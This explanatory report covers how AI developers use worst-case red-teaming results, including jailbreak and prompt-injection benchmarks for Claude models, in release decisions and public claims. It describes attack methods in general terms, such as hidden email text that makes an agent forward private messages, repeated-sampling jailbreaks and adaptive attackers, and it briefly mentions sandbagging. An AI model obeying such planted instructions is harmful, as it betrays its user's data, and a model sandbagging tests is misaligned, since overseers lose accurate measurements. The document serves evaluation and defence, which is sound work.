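# Turning worst-case adversarial results into AI release decisions and public safety claims

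## What typical-case and worst-case tests measure, and who uses the results

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish many of the results. Some tests measure how a model behaves on ordinary requests, and others measure how it behaves when skilled people try to make it fail. The company then has to decide whether to release the model to everyone, restrict it to approved users or hold it back, and it has to make public claims about the model's safety.

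A *typical-case result* measures how a model behaves on ordinary or representative requests, usually as an average rate. A *worst-case result* measures the worst behaviour that a determined tester could bring about within a stated budget. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a hypothetical error-prone model gives a harmfully wrong answer to 1 in every 1,000 ordinary requests, more or less at random. A hypothetical jailbreakable model has never given such an answer in ordinary use, but one way of wording a request makes it answer anything, including questions about biological weapons, every time it is used.

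For the error-prone model, the useful measure is the average failure rate across all traffic. If people send it 10 million requests a day, it fails about 10,000 times. The company can multiply that count by the harm of an average failure, compare the total with the previous model's, and check whether a fix has reduced it. It does not need a theory of how attackers behave, because these failures happen to users who were not trying to cause them.

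The same calculation gives zero for the jailbreakable model. That figure is accurate but almost useless, because the model fails close to 100% of the time for anyone who has the jailbreak wording. Ordinary users do not stumble on that wording, so another 10 million ordinary requests would still give zero. The company needs to estimate who would find the wording, how long the search would take, whether the finder would pass it on, and what those people could then do that they could not do before. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and test the error-prone model with expert attackers. They would probably get a bad answer within the hour, but they would learn very little about whether 10,000 bad answers a day is tolerable.

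A low average offers little reassurance when even one instance of the worst outcome would be too many. This is true of the outcomes covered by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. It covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

### Terms

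A *red team* is a group of people, or an automated system, that tries to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can measure and fix the failures. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A *universal jailbreak* is one method that unlocks a wide range of blocked requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attacking models at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Davies compares it to a recipe because it keeps producing accurate, harmful information through the many exchanges a harmful project needs, rather than a single toxic remark. A *prompt injection* is an attack on the user, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, make it act against the user's wishes.

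The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. It is meaningful only alongside the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the judge, since a system that withstands one attempt may fail at least once in a hundred. A *static attack* comes from a fixed list. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to the target's defences, as a real adversary would. *Attacker effort* is the time, skill and money an attacker needs to reach a given result, and testers often express it in hours of expert work.

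*Safeguards* are the measures that prevent misuse of a capable model: training it to refuse, safety classifiers, monitoring, account checks and bans. A *safety classifier* is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A *false positive* is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, such as a biology student's homework question. The false positive rate is a typical-case result, and it tends to get worse as worst-case results improve, because a classifier strict enough to block more attackers will usually block more harmless requests too.

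*Uplift* is the help a model gives someone in causing harm, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The baseline needs a fixed date, because each new model could look harmless compared with whatever is already on the market. For its lower biological threshold, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023.

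A *release threshold* is a condition, set in advance, that a model or its safeguards must meet before release. A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, is the document in which a company reports its tests of a model when releasing it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk in a given setting stays below a stated level.

### Testing the model and testing the system

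A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may be unable to, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. Someone who tests only the finished product, with every safeguard on, cannot tell which. The difference matters because a jailbreak or the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could remove the safeguards and leave the ability intact.

Developers therefore run two kinds of test. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use tests of dangerous capabilities to establish whether a model needs protections, and red teaming to establish whether the protections suffice. The capability tests measure how well the model does, with no protections in place, on tasks that stand in for the harmful ones. Low scores support a safety case from inability, which argues that the model could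 not give serious help even to someone who had full use of it. High scores rule out that argument, so the company has to add safeguards, attack the protected system and argue from the results that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's current products illustrate the distinction. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Tests of what the bare model can do therefore apply to both products, but tests of how hard Fable's safeguards are to beat don't apply to Mythos.

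A single product's robustness depends on the subject of the request. Davies describes a model that the institute's testers jailbroke in about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and in about ten minutes for other harmful ones, because the developer had concentrated its defences on biology. A system card can therefore accurately report strong protection on biology while people on social media post toxic output from the same model.

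Capability tests can also underestimate what a model can do. In a 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. A newer worry is *sandbagging*, where a model does markedly worse in a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI plans to respond either by using test methods that overcome sandbagging or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

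### What a failed attack proves

One working attack disproves the claim that a system cannot be broken. Failed attacks, however many, show only that the testers found no way to break it in that search, with the budget they had.

Typical-case testing is in a better position because the sample and the future traffic come from the same source, so testers can put a statistical limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 requests at random from ordinary traffic and the model handles all of them properly. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and a larger sample will tighten the limit.

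Three thousand failed attacks don't support such a calculation, because a red team's attempts are not a random sample of what later attackers will try. Outsiders may have more time or a different background, they learn from one another's partial successes, and some will use methods nobody had thought of at the time of the test. The model that can be jailbroken with one particular wording would pass any number of attacks that didn't include that wording.

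Shah and colleagues argue that a developer's own testers failing to cause harm with a model does not show that outsiders will fail too, because a bad actor may put in far more effort. They recommend giving the red team advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences or a deliberately weakened version of them. They also recommend keeping the team separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two do not share blind spots. If the red team still cannot break the system, that is better evidence that outsiders will fail, but it is hard to say how much better. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can measure how difficult a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

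The track record is also a reason for caution. By the time of the talk, which followed work on OpenAI's GPT-5, Davies and the team had spent two years attacking models from most leading companies and had jailbroken every model they tested. The attacks had become much more laborious, which is progress. But the attackers had improved whenever the defenders did, and Davies expected that to continue.

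In capability tests, one successful demonstration shows that a model can do something dangerous, but repeated failures do not show that it can't, so the burden is on developers to rule the danger out. OpenAI acted on this in August 2026, when early tests of its unreleased model Astra showed strong capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls because OpenAI could not rule out the highest level of danger, though it had not yet established that Astra was at that level. Anthropic had faced a similar problem in February when assessing whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. It concluded that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like.

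### From test to decision

Each of the three companies has a written framework that connects tests to decisions by setting capability thresholds. A model that reaches a threshold needs adequate safeguards. Senior staff judge whether they are adequate, and the company reports the outcome in the system card.

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks; version 3.4 has been in effect since 8 July 2026. It lists four thresholds, one of which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.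 The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to deploy. If their case rests largely on other companies' models already posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

This is looser than the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, under which the company had to put the required safeguards in place before releasing a model past the existing thresholds, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accepts on balance that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company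 won't keep, but notes that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and the 2025 text commits the company to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation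 to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, but it would have to acknowledge this publicly. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised changes to the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later it was still using the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach it.

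Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues described it in April 2025, the company first assesses whether a model is capable of causing severe harm. Its developers set thresholds at which misuse becomes possible and tie them to scores on capability tests. They also forecast when a model will reach a threshold so that they have time to prepare. If the model is capable of severe harm, the company secures it against theft and adds protections against misuse.

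The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentator's review of the November system card, calls the borderline decisions "a function of vibes" and asks what higher score would have triggered the next biology threshold. He still agrees with the biology decision and thinks the method gives good results most of the time. Ratings can also change for reasons other than scores. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

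Readers outside the company see little of this process, so it helps to ask three questions about any release, recall or published result: what the testers measured, on which version of the system and with what budget; what the company decided; and what it claimed in public, which the law may now also govern. Suppose a red team spends 200 hours on the jailbreakable model and misses the wording that works. The company might reasonably release the model, with monitoring in case the team overlooked something, and it could truthfully report that 200 hours of expert attack had found no universal jailbreak. A claim that nobody could jailbreak the model would be false, and another 200 hours without a success would not justify it.

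## Claude's prompt-injection results: how the number of attempts changes the figure

Anthropic's published prompt-injection results for its Claude models range from 0% to more than 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests in the number of attempts, the attacker, the task and the safeguards, though the models also changed between November 2025 and September 2026. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% in one version of a test and 78.6% in the next.

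The tests all concern *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages. The agent reads this text when the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and the attack succeeds if the agent forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so there is no need to pick a victim.

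### The headline figures

The best-known figures for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, built by the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan took attacks that had worked on several leading models in a competition among thousands of expert red teamers, then measured how often an attacker would succeed at least once in a given number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the rate was 4.7% for 1 attempt, 33.6% for 10 and 63% for 100.

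These numbers probably overstate the danger from hidden instructions. Anthropic published one chart for attacks hidden in outside material and another that also included direct attacks, meaning jailbreaks and users' own attempts to override the model's instructions. Including direct attacks raised the success rate for every model, and the 63% almost certainly comes from the combined chart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a 16.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts with hidden instructions alone, although Gray Swan and Anthropic had also corrected some of the grading by then. From Opus 4.6 onwards, Anthropic left out the direct attacks.

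Anthropic had retired this benchmark by the time it released Opus 5 in July 2026, because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Gray Swan's replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Each attack is designed to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. For the September results, Gray Swan expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

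| Model | Benchmark | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Agent Red Teaming, all attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent Red Teaming, hidden instructions only | – | – | – | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Same | 0.1% | – | – | 9.6% |
| Mythos 5 | Same | 0.1% | – | – | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Indirect Prompt Injection, July | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | – |
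| Opus 5 | Same | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection, September | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| Fable 5 | Same | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – |
| Fable 5.1 | Same | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

The rows from Opus 4.6 down show results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. None of the Claude models had safeguards aimed specifically at prompt injection.

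Rows in the table are directly comparable only if they share a benchmark and a date. Opus 5's figure for 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, but by then the attack set had grown and Gray Swan was running the test with Anthropic's misuse classifiers switched on. Comparing like with like, Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in July, and Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 in September.

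The single-attempt rates in the first column also stop distinguishing between models once the models resist most attacks. Anthropic gives the same rate, 0.1%, for Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. After 100 attempts, the rates are 9.6%, 6.1% and 4.8%, respectively. Testers therefore have a reason to allow many attempts, even if few real attackers would get that many.

### From one attempt to many

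Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 4.5, the single-attempt success rate p is 0.047. The formula gives 1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38% for ten attempts and 1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99% for a hundred attempts. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, so the formula is a little too high at ten attempts and far too high at a hundred.

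This is probably because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. The 4.7% is an average over scenarios where attacks often succeed and scenarios where they almost never do. The first few attempts break many of the easy scenarios. Further attempts on those scenarios can't raise the figure, because the scenarios already count as broken, and further attempts on the hard ones rarely succeed.

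A simple hypothetical mix of targets gives figures very close to those Gray Swan measured. Suppose 63% of targets have a 7.5% chance of breaking on each attempt and the other 37% never break. The average chance of at least one success is then 4.7% in one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

Other mixtures fit just as well. If 59% of targets break on 7.9% of attempts and the remaining 41% break on 0.1%, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are also about 4.7%, 34% and 63%. But for 1,000 attempts, the first mixture predicts 63% and the second 85%, while the formula for identical targets predicts practically 100%. The published figures don't show which is right, so a company that expects attackers to make 1,000 attempts has to test 1,000 attempts.

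Applying the formula to an average success rate overstates the attacker's chances when some targets are harder than others and the attempts on each target are independent. Learning from failures has the opposite effect, because it makes the attacker's later attempts more likely to succeed. Both effects can occur in the same test.

The coding results for Opus 5 show how strongly successes can cluster in certain scenarios. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and Anthropic reports that 0.56% of all attempts succeeded with extended thinking on. If every scenario had been equally difficult, the formula would predict at least one success in about 27 of the 40. The attacker succeeded at least once in only 13. The 0.56% average therefore overstates the risk to a user in most of these scenarios and greatly understates it in a few.

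### Static lists and adaptive attackers

Both of Gray Swan's benchmarks are static. In each of these system cards, Anthropic warns against relying on static benchmarks. It says fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security" because a model may resist familiar patterns and still fail against new ones. The warning applies to the much-quoted 0.2% and 2.0% for Opus 5.

Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade gets 200 attempts per scenario, but the cards report the results in different ways. For Opus 4.6, the main figure was the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked. By Opus 4.8, it was the share of all attempts that worked, with a count of broken scenarios beside it. When the models operated a computer through its screen, the attack success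 rate was 78.6% for Opus 4.6 and 0.54% for Opus 5, but the first is a share of scenarios and the second a share of attempts. The nearest equivalent to the 78.6% for Opus 5 is one broken scenario out of 14, or about 7%, which is still a large improvement.

A stronger attacker can change the result even when the model stays the same. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood every Shade attack in the screen-operating test, even without safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the test had nothing more to measure and promised stronger attacks. In February, Anthropic reported that the same model failed against the new attacker 28% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

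Opus 4.6 did somewhat better on a single attempt, at 17.8%, and the same within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. In the coding test, no attacks succeeded at either 1 or 200 attempts. However, only the screen-operating test used the strengthened attacker. Against the original attacker, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had a 0% attack success rate on the screen as well. VentureBeat wrongly described the results as the same attack failing in one environment and succeeding in another, and drew a lesson about how risk depends on the environment. Working on a screen may well be riskier than working on code, but this comparison can't show by how much.

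In September, the coding test got its own stronger attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Without safeguards, 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, with at least one success in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's prompt-injection probes, which check incoming material for text that looks like a planted instruction, cut the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

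Anthropic describes this attacker as a stress test that is more permissive than real conditions. Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These differences are a fair reason to expect lower success rates in practice. That reason is weaker for products anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on a private account before sending the victim anything.

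Gray Swan trained Shade's original coding attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the latest ones. A real attacker could gain an advantage over Shade by tuning an attack against the current model. "Adaptive" in these tables can therefore mean that the attacker adapted to an earlier model.

### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

In the browser test, Anthropic puts attacks by professional red teamers into web pages and makes sure the agent sees them. The attacker gets ten attempts per scenario, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. In an earlier version, used for Opus 4.5, the attacker had 100 attempts and another Claude model judged the outcome.

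No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with *auto mode* on. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past one check on the model's inputs and another on its actions. The next table shows how many of the 129 scenarios had at least one successful attack with extended thinking on.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in use when Mythos 5 came out | Updated safeguards or auto mode |
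|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 71 | 25 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 11 | – | 0 |

As in the earlier example of 3,000 ordinary requests, observing no failures only puts an upper bound on the true rate. If a fraction p of all scenarios were breakable, the probability that a random sample of n contains none of them would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. For 129 scenarios, the bound is 2.3%, or about one scenario in 43.

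Ten attempts on the same page, against the same task, are too similar to count as independent trials, so counting all 1,290 attempts and claiming a bound of 0.23% would be wrong. The September version of the test had only 110 scenarios, so Fable 5.1's zero with auto mode gives a slightly weaker bound of 2.7%.

Even the 2.3% bound assumes that the test cases were drawn at random, but attackers choose their targets. Suppose that 2% of the combinations of web page and task have a weakness. A random sample of 129 combinations would include none of them about 7% of the time. An attacker who found one and built a page around it might then succeed against nearly every agent that visits. The bound limits how common weaknesses are in the tested population, but not how often an attacker succeeds after finding one.

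The attacker can also adapt to the protection. For the September version, the red teamers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. Anthropic had called the browser test adaptive in July but no longer did in September. The test shows that auto mode stops a strong set of existing attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks designed with auto mode in mind.

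On the new set, Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, failed in one of 110 scenarios with auto mode on. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

Press coverage went further than the evidence. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called such attacks the biggest security flaw haunting AI agents. The title does hedge with "may", and zero successful attacks is a good result for a product with auto mode on. But the model alone failed in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and showing that the problem is solved would require evidence from attackers who had time to work on auto mode itself.

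Boris Cherny of Anthropic also made a broader claim than the system card did, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the card, Anthropic calls it the most robust *Opus-class* model for coding, tool use, screen operation and browsing. Opus 5 beat the other Claude models on the July benchmark, but the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 had lower attack success rates in coding and in the unprotected browser test. "Very hard" was a reasonable description of the July results, but it fits the September coding results badly, at least for a model without probes.

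Anthropic had been more careful with Opus 4.5, writing that it shared the findings "to demonstrate meaningful progress, not to claim the problem is solved", and that determined attackers with enough time would probably do better than the benchmark showed.

### Which model gave the answer

Results listed under one model's name may include responses from another. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, the product passes it to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic first included these fallbacks in its prompt-injection tests in September.

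In coding, Fable 5.1 failed on 9.26% of attempts against the original Shade attacker, compared with 2.68% for Opus 5. But Opus 4.8 had served 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also had no successes on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, but the overall failure rate was 56.87%, and the attacker broke 38 of 40 scenarios.

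The new model may be very resistant to prompt injection while the product containing it is not. Fable 5.1 answered only the requests its classifier had let through, and these may have been easier to handle safely. Customers get the combined system, so the relevant stress-test result for them is 56.87% with probes off and 12.80% with probes on. The fallback exists to prevent misuse of the model for hacking, but here it made users more exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. Fallbacks made no visible difference in the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark.

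A labelling error also affected the July figures. Gray Swan found that runs marked "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking. In the screen-operating test, the correction raised Opus 5's reported rate without thinking from 0.39%, with 1 of 14 scenarios broken, to 3.57%, with 4 broken. Anyone who had turned thinking off to save money because of the July table would have been relying on a result measured with thinking on.

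Readers also can't assume that a newer model is as resistant as the one it replaced. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in 19 browser scenarios and against its successor, Mythos 5, in 71. In the coding test, the count rose from 0 to 8 out of 40. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, and the September figures should not be treated as results for the new model.

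### Matching a figure to a deployment choice

The right number of attempts depends on the attack. For an email sent to a thousand inboxes, the single-attempt rate is a sensible starting point. At 0.2%, about two agents would follow the instruction on average, and at 4.7%, about 47 would. These averages hold even if the agents' responses aren't independent, although a particular email may do far better or worse than the average attack. For an attacker who keeps trying to get into one company, the success rate within 15, 100 or 200 attempts is more useful. A company that can detect and block repeated attempts could reasonably plan around a rate for fewer attempts.

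The relevant safeguards column depends on the product. For a developer who builds a browser agent on Opus 5 without adding any protection, the starting figure is 11 broken scenarios out of 129. That figure doesn't apply to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent product, because Cowork always runs the probes. The figure of zero applies to Cowork with auto mode on, and it is good evidence for turning auto mode on before letting the agent browse. It doesn't extend to coding, because the published coding tests used the probes alone, without the classifier that blocks actions, even though auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

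Permissions affect how much harm a successful attack can do. Anthropic considers an agent especially exposed when it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Even with safeguards, Opus 4.6 failed in 57.1% of screen-operating scenarios within 200 attack attempts, so a cautious company would have avoided giving an unattended agent running it both permissions. Removing one might leave the success rate unchanged but make many successful attacks harmless. A company could also require a person to approve payments and outgoing messages.

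Anthropic's existing safeguards left Mythos 5 vulnerable in 25 of the 129 browser scenarios, more than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. Anthropic responded by building updated safeguards that reduced the number to zero, but it was still planning to deploy them across its products when the system card came out. For a customer deciding then whether to let the agent browse, 25 was therefore the relevant figure.

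Anthropic has also accepted slightly worse attack results in exchange for fewer false positives. For Opus 4.6, new browser safeguards raised the share of broken scenarios from 0.26% to 0.77%, or from roughly one to three out of 389. According to Anthropic, the new safeguards also cut false positives in real traffic by a factor of 15 and responded faster. Two extra failures in a test of that size could easily be chance, and users may switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting harmless work. The trade looks sensible for routine browsing, but the older, stricter version might have been better for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

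## When two attack success rates can be compared: the Microsoft Research analysis

Claude's attack success rates changed with the number of attempts, the attacker and the safeguards, even though one company published them all. Rates from different companies or research groups are even harder to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper from Microsoft Research, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often can't support conclusions about safety, and they find this problem in several well-cited jailbreak studies.

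The Microsoft Research analysis begins with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Those figures describe only the people in the trial. Concluding that future patients would also do better is an inference from a sample to a population, and it needs at least a statistical test. Calling the new treatment superior is a further step, because side effects and cost may matter as well as survival.

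Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The result wouldn't show which treatment was better, however many patients took part, because more people survive two years than three on any treatment. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak researchers often publish comparisons like this.

### What an attack success rate estimates

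Testers calculate an attack success rate from particular requests, attacks and judgements, but they use it to estimate something more general, namely the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues define that probability through a *threat model* with three parts:

- the success criteria, which state exactly which responses to a request count as harmful
- a distribution of goals, meaning the range of harmful requests the test is supposed to represent and how common each kind is
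- the attacker's conditions, such as access to the system, information, resources and methods

The tester must also decide how to combine attempts. They might make one attempt at each goal, or make fifty and count the goal as reached if any of them works. Most published attack success rates therefore give the share of *goals* reached, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked.

Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate, for example, fail this condition. *Measurement validity* requires that each rate accurately measures its own probability. A bigger sample cannot fix a failure of either condition. A precise definition is not enough either. A tester could define a harmful response as one containing the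 word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

### One attempt against the best of many

One study in the Microsoft Research analysis compares a new attack by Huang and colleagues with an older one on the same model, and reports success rates of 89% for the new attack and 31% for the older one. The new attack produced 392 responses per request and counted as successful if the best of them succeeded, while the older attack had one final response. If a request has just a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, at least one of 392 independent tries will succeed about 98% of the time. The 89% might therefore reflect a better attack or just more tries.

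To separate the two, Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiment with the same 100 harmful requests and several versions of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues had used 49 combinations of the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to every request at every combination, about 240,000 per model, and added two settings with more randomness than those in the original study.

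On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the one-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% at almost every setting and changed noticeably only at the most random ones, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. More randomness therefore spread the chance of a harmful response over more requests, mostly without making a given response more likely to be harmful. The smaller chat model's one-attempt rate rose more clearly.

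As with Opus 4.5's prompt-injection results, the best-of-many rate depends on how successes are spread across requests as well as on their average rate. If the one-attempt rate is 20%, the best-of-49 rate is also 20% when 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, but it is practically 100% when every request succeeds on 20% of attempts.

Simply repeating a request can work almost as well as an elaborate attack. In a second test, which used 160 requests published by Chu and colleagues, repeating each unaltered request 50 times with highly random sampling gave a success rate of 83% on the smaller Llama 2 chat model. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues had tested scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable either. But researchers who report the best of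 many attempts should at least show that their attack beats repeating the unaltered request the same number of times.

### Requests that broke no policy

Another problem with those 160 requests is that many succeeded without any jailbreak. Chu and colleagues wrote ten for each of 16 kinds of conduct that large AI providers prohibit. Between 31% and 52% of the unmodified requests counted as successes, depending on the model, and in some categories the figure was 80% or more. Rates this high suggest that either the models were very unsafe or the requests were not very harmful.

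Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One of the adult-content requests was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?", which no reasonable reading of a provider's policy would forbid a model to answer. They checked the ten political requests against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request and would clearly have been allowed for two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model *could* do something prohibited instead of asking it to do so. In the sample answers that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

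Chu and colleagues concluded that political jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. That may be the share of requests the models answered, but it is poor evidence that they broke the policy.

Comparisons between categories of harm have the same weakness. If the political requests are mild and the weapons requests are extreme, a model will look weak on politics and strong on weapons whatever its defences. Researchers rarely try to match the difficulty of requests across categories. The comparison would be meaningful if the requests came from real traffic, because it would show how often each kind of harmful request gets an answer in practice.

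### Errors by the judge

Large tests usually rely on another AI model to decide which attacks succeeded. Suppose the true success rate is t, the judge catches a share c of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share w of failures. On average, the test will then report

measured rate = c × t + w × (1 − t)

In a hypothetical example, the true success rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288, or about 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. In 10,000 attacks, the judge would report 288 successes, of which only 90 would be real.

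Comparisons can mislead when the judge inflates some systems' rates more than others, though they might hold if it inflated every rate in the same way. Suppose a second model has the same true rate of 1% but writes blunter refusals, so the judge wrongly counts only 1% of failed attacks as successes. The second model's measured rate is 1.9%. The company could announce that it had cut successful attacks by a third when only the refusals had become easier to read.

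Reporting the judge's overall accuracy does not solve this. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. They also cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

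A tester who knows c and w can calculate the true rate from the measured one, but when successful attacks are rare, the result is very sensitive to w. In the first illustration, the corrected rate would be 1.6% if the tester believed that the judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of failed attacks, but 0.4% if the tester believed that the judge wrongly flagged 2.5%.

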